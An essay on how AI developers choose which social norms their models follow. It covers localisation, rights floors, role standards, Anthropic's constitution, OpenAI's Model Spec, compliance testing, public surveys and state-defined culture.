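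Under the same approach, the other assistant would write the landlord's letter. Wynn and colleagues also point out that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, so enforcement is evidence that a norm exists but not that it is good. Enforcement also mainly reflects the wishes of people with the power to punish, and the family has no such power. A defender could reply that the town belongs to a larger community whose courts may forbid discrimination. But this only helps where the law protects the tenants, and the developer still has to choose which community counts.

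A more modest aim is to adapt to local use without claiming to understand the culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on language technology and culture. In 40% of the papers, the researchers said they covered only a few cultures, and in 12% they said their data did not capture change. Zhou and colleagues trace such problems to a mistaken view of culture as a collection of facts.

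Their argument depends on what people write down. Americans in the Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", and using the word is a sign of belonging there. But a web page stating that Midwesterners say "pop" records what its author believes about Midwesterners. A system that collects such statements therefore learns stereotypes, including true ones, and misses customs that nobody writes about. Stereotypes can also become outdated. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

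Zhou and colleagues instead suggest localisation, the ordinary practice of adapting software to a market. The developer names the application and its users, and adapts only what those users need. For a health chatbot, the most useful boundary may be between people with more and less medical knowledge, not between nationalities. The bank could test which form of address its customers prefer, without a theory of national politeness. A general-purpose assistant is harder to localise, because it has no single application or audience. Localisation also gives a developer no reason to refuse the landlord, who is a local user with a clear request. Zhou and colleagues accept that choosing whom to serve is an ideological decision, and argue that developers should make it openly.

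A fixed minimum standard of rights and safety would give a model a reason to resist some changes in norms. The model would follow local norms that meet the standard, but users and neighbours could not lower it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social processes may be a moral necessity, and a minimum standard lets a model do so without judging each community separately. It also protects minorities whose views fine-tuning may have erased. A company can base the standard on outside sources. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*.

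It is hard to decide where to set the floor. A floor that rules out only grave abuses may not cover one landlord's letter, but if it covers every kind of unfairness, it will override many local norms, and people will object that a foreign company has imposed its own morality. Any written floor will become outdated, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows, since it dates from 1948 and does not mention sexual orientation. A floor also can't help the bank choose between the two words for "you", because both are compatible with human rights.

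Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a fourth position in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), arguing that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than match anyone's raw preferences. In the kidney study, this would mean asking whether someone who allocates organs should consider a patient's criminal record at all, even if laypeople often do. A good bank clerk addresses customers as they wish. A good letting agent serves the landlord but also owes applicants a fair hearing, so the assistant should decline to write the letter.

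An example from Zhou and colleagues supports the idea that a model's role differs from a person's. In an AI-written podcast script, a host mentions films "your grandma might watch". This remark builds rapport when a human host makes it, but a model has no grandmother and no memories of watching films with her. Human norms therefore don't always transfer to a model, even when it has learned them correctly. But roles also depend on culture, and the town's own letting agents may see turning the family away as part of their job. A general-purpose assistant is too new to have an agreed role. The position works only if the tenants help to set the standard, and it leaves open who should invite them to do so.

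For these two cases, it seems best to let local use decide the word for "you" and to protect the family with a floor or role standard. But a model also has to recognise which kind of case it faces. Suppose people in the town use the formal word with one another and the informal one with adults from the minority. An assistant that learned politeness from local use would also learn the insult, especially since models tend to copy habits along with rules. Even a form of address can harm a minority, so the developer can't sort norms by topic in advance.

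### Who writes the rules now?

The developers of the most widely used models decide which norms those models follow. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The constitution replaced a 2023 version and explains the company's reasons at length, so that Claude can apply them to situations that no rule anticipated. This approach could help with new norms, since a model that understands why courtesy matters may not need a new rule about pronouns, but it also makes the model's choices harder to predict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges outside reviewers.

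OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has changed how it treats social norms. Its first version, from May 2024, listed respect for them under the aim of reflecting well on OpenAI, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows. The October 2026 version treats following relevant social and professional norms as part of acting with care for the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also adds a default on following relevant social norms and guidance on how memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. OpenAI plans further changes as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback. Real-world use and feedback provide evidence quickly, but they overrepresent the people who use the product most or complain most.

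OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set red lines on human rights that apply whatever the defaults are, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version leaves them unchanged. He also quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". On that view, a model should not act on an expected change in norms before it happens. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The word "relevant" leaves one such case unresolved, because the landlord and the family would disagree about which norms are relevant.

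OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But setting red lines and default behaviour for more than a billion people already involves moral decisions on a large scale, which the company can narrow or share but not avoid.

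Models also do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents, with the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but OpenAI says its current ones do not yet fully follow the new Spec either. Outside checks on the documents are at an early stage. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that developers have had little independent guidance on how to write these documents, and offer some.

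### Asking the public

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave and compared their views with its own rules, the Model Spec. Most agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts that respondents disagreed with.

This is a real but small transfer of influence. The World Values Survey questions about as many people in each country as OpenAI did in the whole world. If the 1,000 people were spread evenly over 20 countries, there would be 50 per country, and a national result of 50% could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. That is too imprecise to detect a changing norm in one country, let alone the views of a minority within it. OpenAI also chose which disagreements to act on. A stronger version would repeat the survey regularly, include more people from groups that a norm could harm, and publish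 a reason for each change OpenAI rejected.

### When a government defines the culture

An elected government has a better claim than a foreign company to speak for a country, and the 2025 Model Spec already allowed for changes in behaviour because of local laws. Some governments, including India's, also pay for national models. But a government may present its own preferences as the national culture and leave out critics and minorities. China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", a standard that comes from the state rather than from any measurement of what people believe.

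A developer would find such a distortion hard to detect if the government also punished dissent. Survey respondents would answer cautiously, users would avoid certain complaints, and the people visibly punished would be those who broke the official norm. All these signals would seem to confirm the government's account. The developer could ask people who had left the country, but their views may differ from those of people who stayed.
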